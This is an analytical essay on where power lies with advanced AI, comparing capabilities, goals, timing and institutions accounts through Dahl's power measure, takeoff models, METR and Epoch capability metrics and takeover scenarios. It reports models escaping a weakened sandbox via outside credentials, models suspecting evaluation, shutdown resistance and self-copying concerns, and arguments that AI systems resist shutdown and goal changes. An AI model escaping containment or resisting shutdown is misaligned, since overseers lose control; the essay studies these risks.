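# Where Power Sits with Advanced AI: Capabilities, Goals, Timing or Institutions

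## What power means and four answers to where it sits

Power, in the broadest sense, is the ability to bring about outcomes, including ones that others would resist. Much of the writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence is about whether people in general will keep power in this sense, whether a few companies or governments will gather it, or whether AI systems could come to have it themselves. Writers who share these worries still disagree about where the decisive power lies. The capabilities account places it in what AI systems can do, and the goals account in what they pursue and who set those goals. The timing account places it with those who act first or decide when things happen, and the institutions account in the laws, organisations and dependencies that determine whose wishes count. These four accounts are a way of ordering a scattered literature, not an established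 taxonomy, and no single source seems to set out all four side by side.

A few technical terms recur. In a training run, computers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal settings, which gives the model its abilities. Computing power is the processing capacity used in a training run, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards an objective with little human direction. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. "Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time.

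### Who could stop a frontier training run tomorrow?

The developer could, and one developer recently did something close to it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model develops its basic capabilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company wanted stronger safeguards before it continued, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale internal research continued in the meantime.

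Governments were in a weaker position. On 16 November, a report by California's Government Operations Agency proposed letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The state has no such authority today, and the proposal needs the legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, 2026). In Washington, the Trump administration had set up what Conner described as licensing in all but name (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). When he wrote in October, the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

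Those are the facts about who may say stop. The four accounts differ on how much they settle.

On the capabilities account, an order to halt works only if the system cannot get round it. The California plan makes some allowance for this. Independent technical bodies would regularly test that advanced models cannot resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from the Companies* (2026). The plan also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. On the goals account, a system's ability to evade a halt is dangerous only if the system pursues something the halt would frustrate, and the developer's ability to stop matters only if its leaders want to stop. On the timing account, the outcome depends on whether the order arrives before the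 run is over. Amodei moved the start date. A California order would take effect at once, with court review afterwards; if the review came first, the order could come too late. On the institutions account, the outcome depends on who has authority over the developer and whose cooperation a run requires, so legislators, courts and the cloud companies that rent out computing power also matter.

All four answers could be true at once. Comparing them requires knowing what it means to have power, and political theorists have disagreed about that since long before AI.

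### Dahl's definition and the faces of power

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He gave the example of a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. If a policeman orders the same drivers to turn off their usual route and they do, he has power over them.

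Dahl gave this a simple measure. Let $p_1$ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and $p_2$ the probability that B responds in that way if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

$$M = p_1 - p_2.$$

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from his teacher leaves the chance at one in a hundred, then $M = 0$ and the teacher has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If the teacher threatens to fail him, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred while nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings changes, then $M = 0.98$. $M$ can also be negative. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead, the father affects what his son does, but not in the way he wanted. Dahl noted that the measure does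 not depend on what A intends.

The formula applies only if A's act comes before B's response and there is some connection between them. Dahl illustrated the time condition with an imaginary company whose president gets instant compliance whenever he announces a policy. The head of the sales department, however, had proposed every one of those policies to him first. An observer who looked only at the announcements would wrongly identify the president as the person with power.

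Dahl also separated the base of someone's power (the resources they could use), the means (how they use them), the scope (which responses they can get) and the amount (the change in probability). A base has no effect until someone uses it. He argued that there is no satisfactory way to combine all this into one total. For example, he could get ten students to attend a Friday examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Any answer to which of them had more power is arbitrary unless one first decides how to compare the two relationships. Similarly, one can't say whether an AI company is "more powerful" than a government without specifying over what.

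Dahl limited his definition of power to relations among people and human groups. Extending it to AI systems is fairly easy because his measure ignores the intentions of whoever holds power, so we can apply it without deciding whether an AI system has intentions.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected to how Dahl and other political scientists had studied American cities. Those researchers examined contested decisions, recorded who got their way, and found power widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also exercise power when they sustain values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up. In New Haven, Dahl had judged a civic body called the CAC to be nearly powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the record would look the same if the CAC were so powerful that the mayor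 never proposed anything it might oppose. This second face of power is now usually discussed as agenda control, the power to decide which options people consider and in what order.

Steven Lukes added a third face of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) summarises it as the deepest form of power, which shapes people's perceptions and preferences, and so what they regard as natural or cannot imagine being otherwise. It is the hardest face to study because there may be no conflict to observe, and engineered contentment looks much like ordinary contentment.

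A training run could go ahead because a board debated a pause and voted it down, because the board's chair kept any such proposal off the agenda, or because the staff had come to think of each new run as inevitable and so nobody drafted a proposal. Dahl's formula can accommodate all three cases if one compares the right pair of situations. For the CAC, the relevant comparison is between what the mayor proposed and what he would have proposed had the CAC wanted something else, because its veto count would be zero whether or not it influenced him.

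### Power to act, power over others, and being in control

Dahl, his critics and Lukes in his early work all treated power as something that one party has over another. An older tradition treats it as a capacity to do things. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the split with Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and Thomas Hobbes, who defined it as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. Some theorists, including Lukes in his later work, regard power over others as one kind of power to do things, the capacity to impose one's will. Others, such as Hanna Pitkin, think the two are different concepts and should not be conflated. The broad definition of power as the ability to bring about outcomes follows the later Lukes, but the distinction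 is still useful in particular cases. For example, a model that can find flaws in software has power to do something, but whether that gives the model, its developer or its user power over anyone depends on how the software's owners can respond.

The literature on AI risk most often uses "power" in the capacity sense. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the word for roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, which would include money, computing power and freedom from interference. This definition suits his argument, which relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means. In Dahl's vocabulary, though, much of what Carlsmith calls power is a base. A warehouse of chips changes nobody's behaviour until someone uses it or threatens to, and readers of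 both literatures can easily mistake a stock of resources for an effect on other people.

A related notion, control, has had a looser life. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even authors who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom say what control is. On their own definition, to be in control is to be able to set goals and reliably reach them, where the goals have to be plausibly within reach and must not be bound to come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody who plays the lottery honestly controls whether they win. Being in control then requires four things:

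- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the capacity to react in time;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the whole and those of its parts.

Control in this sense is always relative to someone and to a level. A company may lose control of one product and keep control of its business. People can also lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges can no longer reliably do their job even though no AI has taken it over. Much writing about AI takeover leaves out cases like this because it covers only whether people can constrain the AI.

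Some social theorists reject this definition, holding that outsiders can never control a complex system such as a polity or a market and can only disturb it. They recommend watching how a system works and shaping the conditions in which it operates. Chin and colleagues reply that this is close to what they mean by control. That seems right, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis.

### Four accounts of where power sits

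The capabilities account holds that power goes to whoever, or whatever, has the most capable systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is its best-known proponent. Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind it. Planning, learning and communicating have given humans, collectively, more control over their surroundings than any other species has, and human brains are nowhere near a hard limit on these abilities. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer clocks run about ten million times faster, a comparison he takes from Bostrom. Systems with much more of these abilities could therefore be expected to have much more control. Carlsmith finds the analogy with other species suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He also allows that the skills that bring power in the real world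 can change dramatically as society and technology change, which is a concession to the institutions account.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is a leading proponent of the goals account, which holds that what matters most is what the systems pursue and who set those goals. Chin and colleagues describe his *Human Compatible* (2019) as arguing that the central difficulty of advanced AI is making machine objectives match human values, rather than intelligence itself. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong objective would work against the people cleaning up after it. Two equally capable systems could therefore leave people in very different positions, depending on their objectives. The account also covers human goals, because someone chose what each system is for.

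The timing account has no standard statement. It joins two ideas that usually appear separately, that power lies in acting faster than others can respond and that it lies in deciding when things start, when they stop and in what order they happen. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to intervene, which illustrates the first idea. Amodei's delay is an example of the second. Tumin and Edelmann come nearest to a general theory by proposing "pre-emptive power" as a fourth face of power beside the classic three. They describe systems that forecast what is likely to happen, prepare a response and trigger it before anyone has consciously made a decision. A trader or a doctor then chooses among options that software has already filtered. Their issues paper doesn't measure how often this happens, and it is more about anticipation than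 speed. They also insist that such power belongs to whole arrangements of software, people and rules, so the paper supports a timing account only in part.

On the institutions account, power lies in the laws, organisations and dependencies that determine whose wishes count. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made an influential case for this view in 2025 with their work on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on people less. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences through ordinary incentives, without any system trying to take over. Someone who holds this view would ask who pays for the training run, whose permission it needs, and what would happen to a government that tried to refuse.

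### The change-one-factor test

Asking where power "sits" suggests that power is a substance stored somewhere. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thought this was a basic error, because power is a relation that exists only in action and nobody can own a quantity of it. Her objection is fair, but we can meet it by treating the phrase as shorthand for the kind of comparison already in Dahl's definition. For a given outcome, power sits with a factor to the extent that changing that factor, with the others held fixed, changes the outcome or its likelihood.

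Many disputes between the four accounts arise because people have different outcomes in mind. One such outcome is whether Anthropic begins pre-training its flagship model in November 2026. If the company's leadership decided differently and everything else stayed the same, the run would presumably begin then. Without the California report, the delay would still happen, if Amodei's explanation is accurate. The leadership's decision therefore had power over this outcome, and the state's recommendations had little or none. Anthropic's decision makes far less difference to whether any company begins a comparable run this winter, since its competitors can go ahead.

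The test cannot rank factors that are each necessary. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026) lists what a binding federal AI law would need: a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature, or else 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Suppose a bill has its House majority, exactly 60 senators and a willing president. Losing any one of the three would defeat the bill, so each scores a full 1 on Dahl's measure. The scores add up to 3 and give no ground for saying that one of the three has more of the power than the others. The test shows only that each can block the law and none can pass it alone. Comparing them further requires asking which is most likely to change position, who could bring that about and what it would take. Wiblin judges that, at the current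 level of public concern, the 60 votes are probably attainable and an override is not. That makes the president the one to watch, even though his consent is no more necessary than the Senate's in this example.

Factors that can substitute for each other cause the opposite problem. If two companies are each ready to build the same system, stopping only one changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though together they determine whether the system gets built. Changing both factors at once solves this.

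Holding the rest fixed is also harder in practice than in theory, because people adjust to one another, as New Haven's mayor may have adjusted to the CAC. Dahl deliberately avoided equating power with cause, and his probabilities alone do not rule out that a third factor influenced both A and B. Nobody can rerun a law or a company's decision under different conditions, so people have to judge what would otherwise have happened. With AI systems, researchers can sometimes make a direct comparison by giving two models of different ability the same task, tools and instructions, and seeing whether the result differs.

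## Judging what the systems can do and how far ability becomes power

Such comparisons can show that a more capable model gets a different result on a given task. The capabilities account is the much stronger claim that a large enough lead in ability brings power over people in general, whatever laws or rivals stand in the way. To judge a plan or scenario on this account, one has to know how large the lead is and how it would change what other people do.

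### From better machines to a decisive lead

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

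Good did not say how fast this would go. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the speed as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ ("recalcitrance") is how hard further improvement is. While a fixed number of human researchers do all the work and $R$ stays constant, $I$ grows linearly. Once the system does most of the research itself, $O$ grows with $I$. If $O = cI$ and $R$ is still constant, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of $(R \ln 2)/c$. But if $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear again. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on whether $O$ grows faster than $R$.

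Bostrom then argued that the leading project's power depends on how fast AI improves. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts, so a lead of a few months is enough. If this takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time, and none will dominate. He thought either outcome was possible for anything in between.

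Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that people can predict who would win a contest without predicting how. Someone playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. In the same way, if nobody can think of how a superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking) would defeat humanity, that is poor evidence that it couldn't. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would win. We are confident about chess because the two sides start with equal pieces and there is a long record of games, and no such record exists for contests between AI systems and societies.

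### Does the power go to the company or to the machine?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) applies the argument to AI companies. AI systems can now find flaws in important software, so developers need AI to find and patch those flaws fast enough. She expects that defending against fraud, propaganda and drones will also come to require AI. Militaries would then depend on AI for protection against other AI. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so one company's model can help guard against another's. But if AI enormously speeds up AI research, the same gap in months would become a much larger gap in ability, and the only defence against the leader's AI might be that same AI.

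Her conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, meaning that AI goes quickly from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. The company must also either train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, while police and armed forces rely on that AI, or keep its best system to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. Cotra proposes countering the first route by requiring companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and the second by requiring them to sell any model they use internally. Outsiders would have to verify that companies met both requirements. She is doubtful about deliberately keeping several companies level, since a tighter race leaves each of them less room for safety work.

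One objection is that rivals can copy the leader's methods. Globaia, a site that compiles data on AI progress, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project think China could probably steal the training recipe and follow within a few months. But in a very fast takeoff, a lead of a few months would be enough for Cotra's argument to hold. A reader of her essay thought it more likely that governments would nationalise the companies, at least in part. The lead would then remain, but a country's executive branch would control it.

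Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Control Inversion* that nobody would hold this power, because superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. He takes meaningful control to require that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that they could not do this with a superintelligence. First, control is a contest, and people would face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and in too much depth for human direction to mean much. Third, competition pushes developers to delegate more and more and to neglect strict controls.

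Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of their company. During what feels to the executive like an eight-hour day, the company works 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Even if the staff are entirely loyal, most decisions will have been made before the executive hears of them. Aguirre concludes that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because winning would only determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world. He allows that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory stay under control.

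Cotra and Aguirre differ mainly on whether a company can make a vastly superhuman system reliably loyal. Cotra's company takeover scenario assumes it can, though she also worries about the case where it can't. If Aguirre is right that it can't, selling every internal model to the public would mainly spread the problem.

### How researchers measure ability

Both arguments need a fast takeoff, so it matters how quickly ability is growing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

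$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not how long the model itself runs. A model might finish a person's week of work in an hour.

Time horizons rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, although METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and growth was still exponential, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from the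 news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend of doubling about every four months.

The same update reports poor results on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success, works less well when success is vague or slow to confirm. It works well for coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer.

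Ramez Naam and METR agree that the tests favour tidy tasks, but they disagree about how much this matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks it makes the famous charts badly misleading. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real research work is messier and the horizons are much shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. However, that trend covers only four months at one company, and Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail.

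A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI models the expected result of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as a function of $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, against 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Globaia puts the record at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is 24 points above GPT-5, but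 calling the model 16% more capable would be meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary.

The index can only reflect what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a separate benchmark based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience, a skill people use constantly in a new job.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A model has to complete many steps in sequence, from the first break-in to a protected target. This is closer to exercising power than answering exam questions is, because one successful step achieves little if the model can't continue. But unless people defend the network during the test, the result can't show whether the attack would still have worked once someone noticed it.

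### Has the feedback loop started?

Good's loop requires AI to speed up AI research. A small METR team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff to find out whether it does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the increase as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Staff mostly used the models as assistants.

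The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

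In Bostrom's terms, AI has probably raised $O$ at one company, but it is still unclear whether $O$ will keep rising faster than $R$. The data fit a single jump to 29 points a year as well as they fit a feedback loop. If the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. In the AI Futures Project's model, where each gain speeds up the next, it will equal four to five years. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

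### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies are on the same curve and one is ahead by a time $L$. If horizons double every $T$, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

$$r = 2^{L/T}.$$

With a lead of four months and a doubling time of four months, $r = 2$. With November's doubling time of 3.6 months, $r$ is about 2.2. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which gives $r = 2^{122/89}$, or about 2.6. If a feedback loop cut the doubling time to one month, $r$ would be 16, which is how a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability in Cotra's argument.

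It is tempting to read $r$ as a ratio of power, but it isn't even a ratio of success. Take METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, a value chosen for simplicity, and compare a model with a 40-hour horizon to one with an 80-hour horizon:

| Length of task for a person | Success, 40-hour horizon | Success, 80-hour horizon | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 91% | 95% | 4 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 67% | 17 |
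| 400 hours | 9% | 17% | 8 |

The doubled horizon matters a lot for week-long tasks but little for half-day ones, which both models nearly always complete. How large the lead looks also depends on the scale. The same four-month lead that doubles the horizon is a little under five points on the Epoch index, which rises 14 points a year.

Power in Dahl's sense depends on how other people's behaviour changes, and it can be far greater or far less than $r$. The lead may decide the contest if a company's network has one serious flaw that only the better model can find, but it may not help at all if the leader needs a permit for a power station.

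### Humans with AI tools

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think the usual picture of AI against humanity gets the contest wrong. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, which they wrote when GPT-3 was still a prominent language model, compares a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They accept for the sake of argument that AI systems with long-term goals will exist, but they doubt that such systems will have a large advantage over people who use AI for short, checkable pieces of work.

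Their main reason is that intelligence has diminishing returns as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage disappears over longer periods because the weather is chaotic. They think the same is true of business and politics. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it and earned a third as much. If running a large organisation depended mainly on raw cognitive ability, they argue, boards would pick chief executives from the top 0.1%.

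They also point out that training is difficult when a system gets its reward only at the end of a long series of actions. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts with 100 steps reach the reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts with 1,000 steps do.

This has partly held up. METR's November results showed strong gains on checkable tasks and weak ones on judgement, which is roughly what they would have expected. But reinforcement learning, which they thought had achieved little outside games, has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and models can now do tasks about a week long. The Swedish figures compare people with one another, so they can't show what ability far outside the human range would do.

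A footnote in Barak and Edelman's own essay is a bigger problem for their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the chess program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing. Barak and Edelman can reply that the world is much less predictable than chess, but the argument then depends on whether unpredictability would still handicap very capable systems.

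Their essay also answers Aguirre's slow executive. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, though it took thousands of years to discover. People might therefore oversee systems that they could never match. This works when a decision has a short explanation, but not when a plan's only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

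### Intelligence without authority

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains because, he writes, that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar distinction and argues that people can stop AI capabilities from turning into power by limiting what the systems may do.

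Patel's examples show that an individual's intelligence is a poor guide to their power. They are weaker evidence about groups, and a capable AI model could run as thousands of nearly identical copies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that human groups have to combine planners, leaders and workers who each lack something, while copies of one model could all have the same aims and all the skills. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. Their ability would still become power, but through money and contracts, which people can tax, regulate or refuse.

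Anthropic's newest release shows how much what users can do with a model depends on permission. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos. Any difference in what two customers can do to a third party's network therefore comes from access, not the model's ability. Price is a small obstacle by comparison, at $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Training a rival model, however, takes vast numbers of chips.

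Physical work is a further limit, because even a plan that impresses on paper needs somebody who can make it succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic had teams of specialists use Mythos 5.2 on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages from Anthropic's system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

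### Skills that convert more directly

Hacking avoids most of these obstacles. A working exploit needs no authority or trust, and the target is already connected to the internet. This is the best reply to Patel, and a good deal of evidence supported it in 2026. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3%. Mythos missed about 190, 44% fewer than the roughly 342 Opus missed. The test is Anthropic's own, and since the flaws were already public, the models may have come across some of them in training. There is also evidence from real software. In July, Epoch AI described a spike in reported vulnerabilities after the release of Claude Mythos as a sign that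 AI was finding them at scale.

But software owners can use the same skill. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics, even though each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Barak and Edelman seem right here that what matters is how the attacker's AI compares with the defender's. A company that patches with last year's model, or doesn't patch at all, is in a much worse position than Mozilla.

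Persuasion is harder to assess. Bostrom listed social manipulation among the skills that could give an AI system great power. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, noting that superior intelligence is little help in getting a bone away from a dog. But people are more open to argument than dogs are. In an experiment with 900 participants, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given some personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and a political campaign only needs to persuade enough people to change a result. Still, shifting someone's opinion in one debate falls far short of getting them to hand over money, votes or passwords, which are the responses that would count as power.

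### Signs that a capability judgement has gone wrong

A conclusion about power is suspect if it rests only on a capability score. For example, the argument "The model has a week-long horizon, so it could overpower a government" leaves out what the model would have access to, whose behaviour would change, and what AI the government would be using.

The judgement also covers only the models on sale, which is another warning sign. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace relies on internal models. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public releases could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

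A verdict is also suspect if a small change in method would reverse it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 can't show whether the speedup has reached a factor of two.

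Staff impressions deserve particular caution. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing were flawed. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence and estimated a factor of about two for the company as a whole.

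An accurate capability score can still predict behaviour badly. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Based on ability alone, one would expect the newest model to escape most often. Some of the drop may be an effect of the test, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated.

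## Judging what the systems pursue and who decided it

Anthropic's sandbox tests suggest that ability limits what a model can do but doesn't determine how often the model does it. Someone who holds the goals account would therefore ask what the systems in any plan, law or scenario pursue, and who chose those goals. The second question matters most when a system reliably follows instructions, because its power then belongs to whoever gives them.

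### Why different goals might lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. If its only goal is to win games, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would win fewer games if it were off. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro concluded that almost any goal-directed system will tend to protect itself and its goals, improve itself and gather resources, unless its designers take special care.

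Bostrom developed this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), pairing instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). If so, we can't count on a very intelligent system to want sensible things, but instrumental convergence would still let us predict some of its behaviour. A system that only wants to calculate digits of pi might take over other people's computers without ill will towards them.

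Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't show that developers are likely to build a system with strange goals. A system trained for a task seems more likely to have that task as its goal than one picked at random. Gallow calls this a fair concern in *Instrumental Divergence* but then sets it aside.

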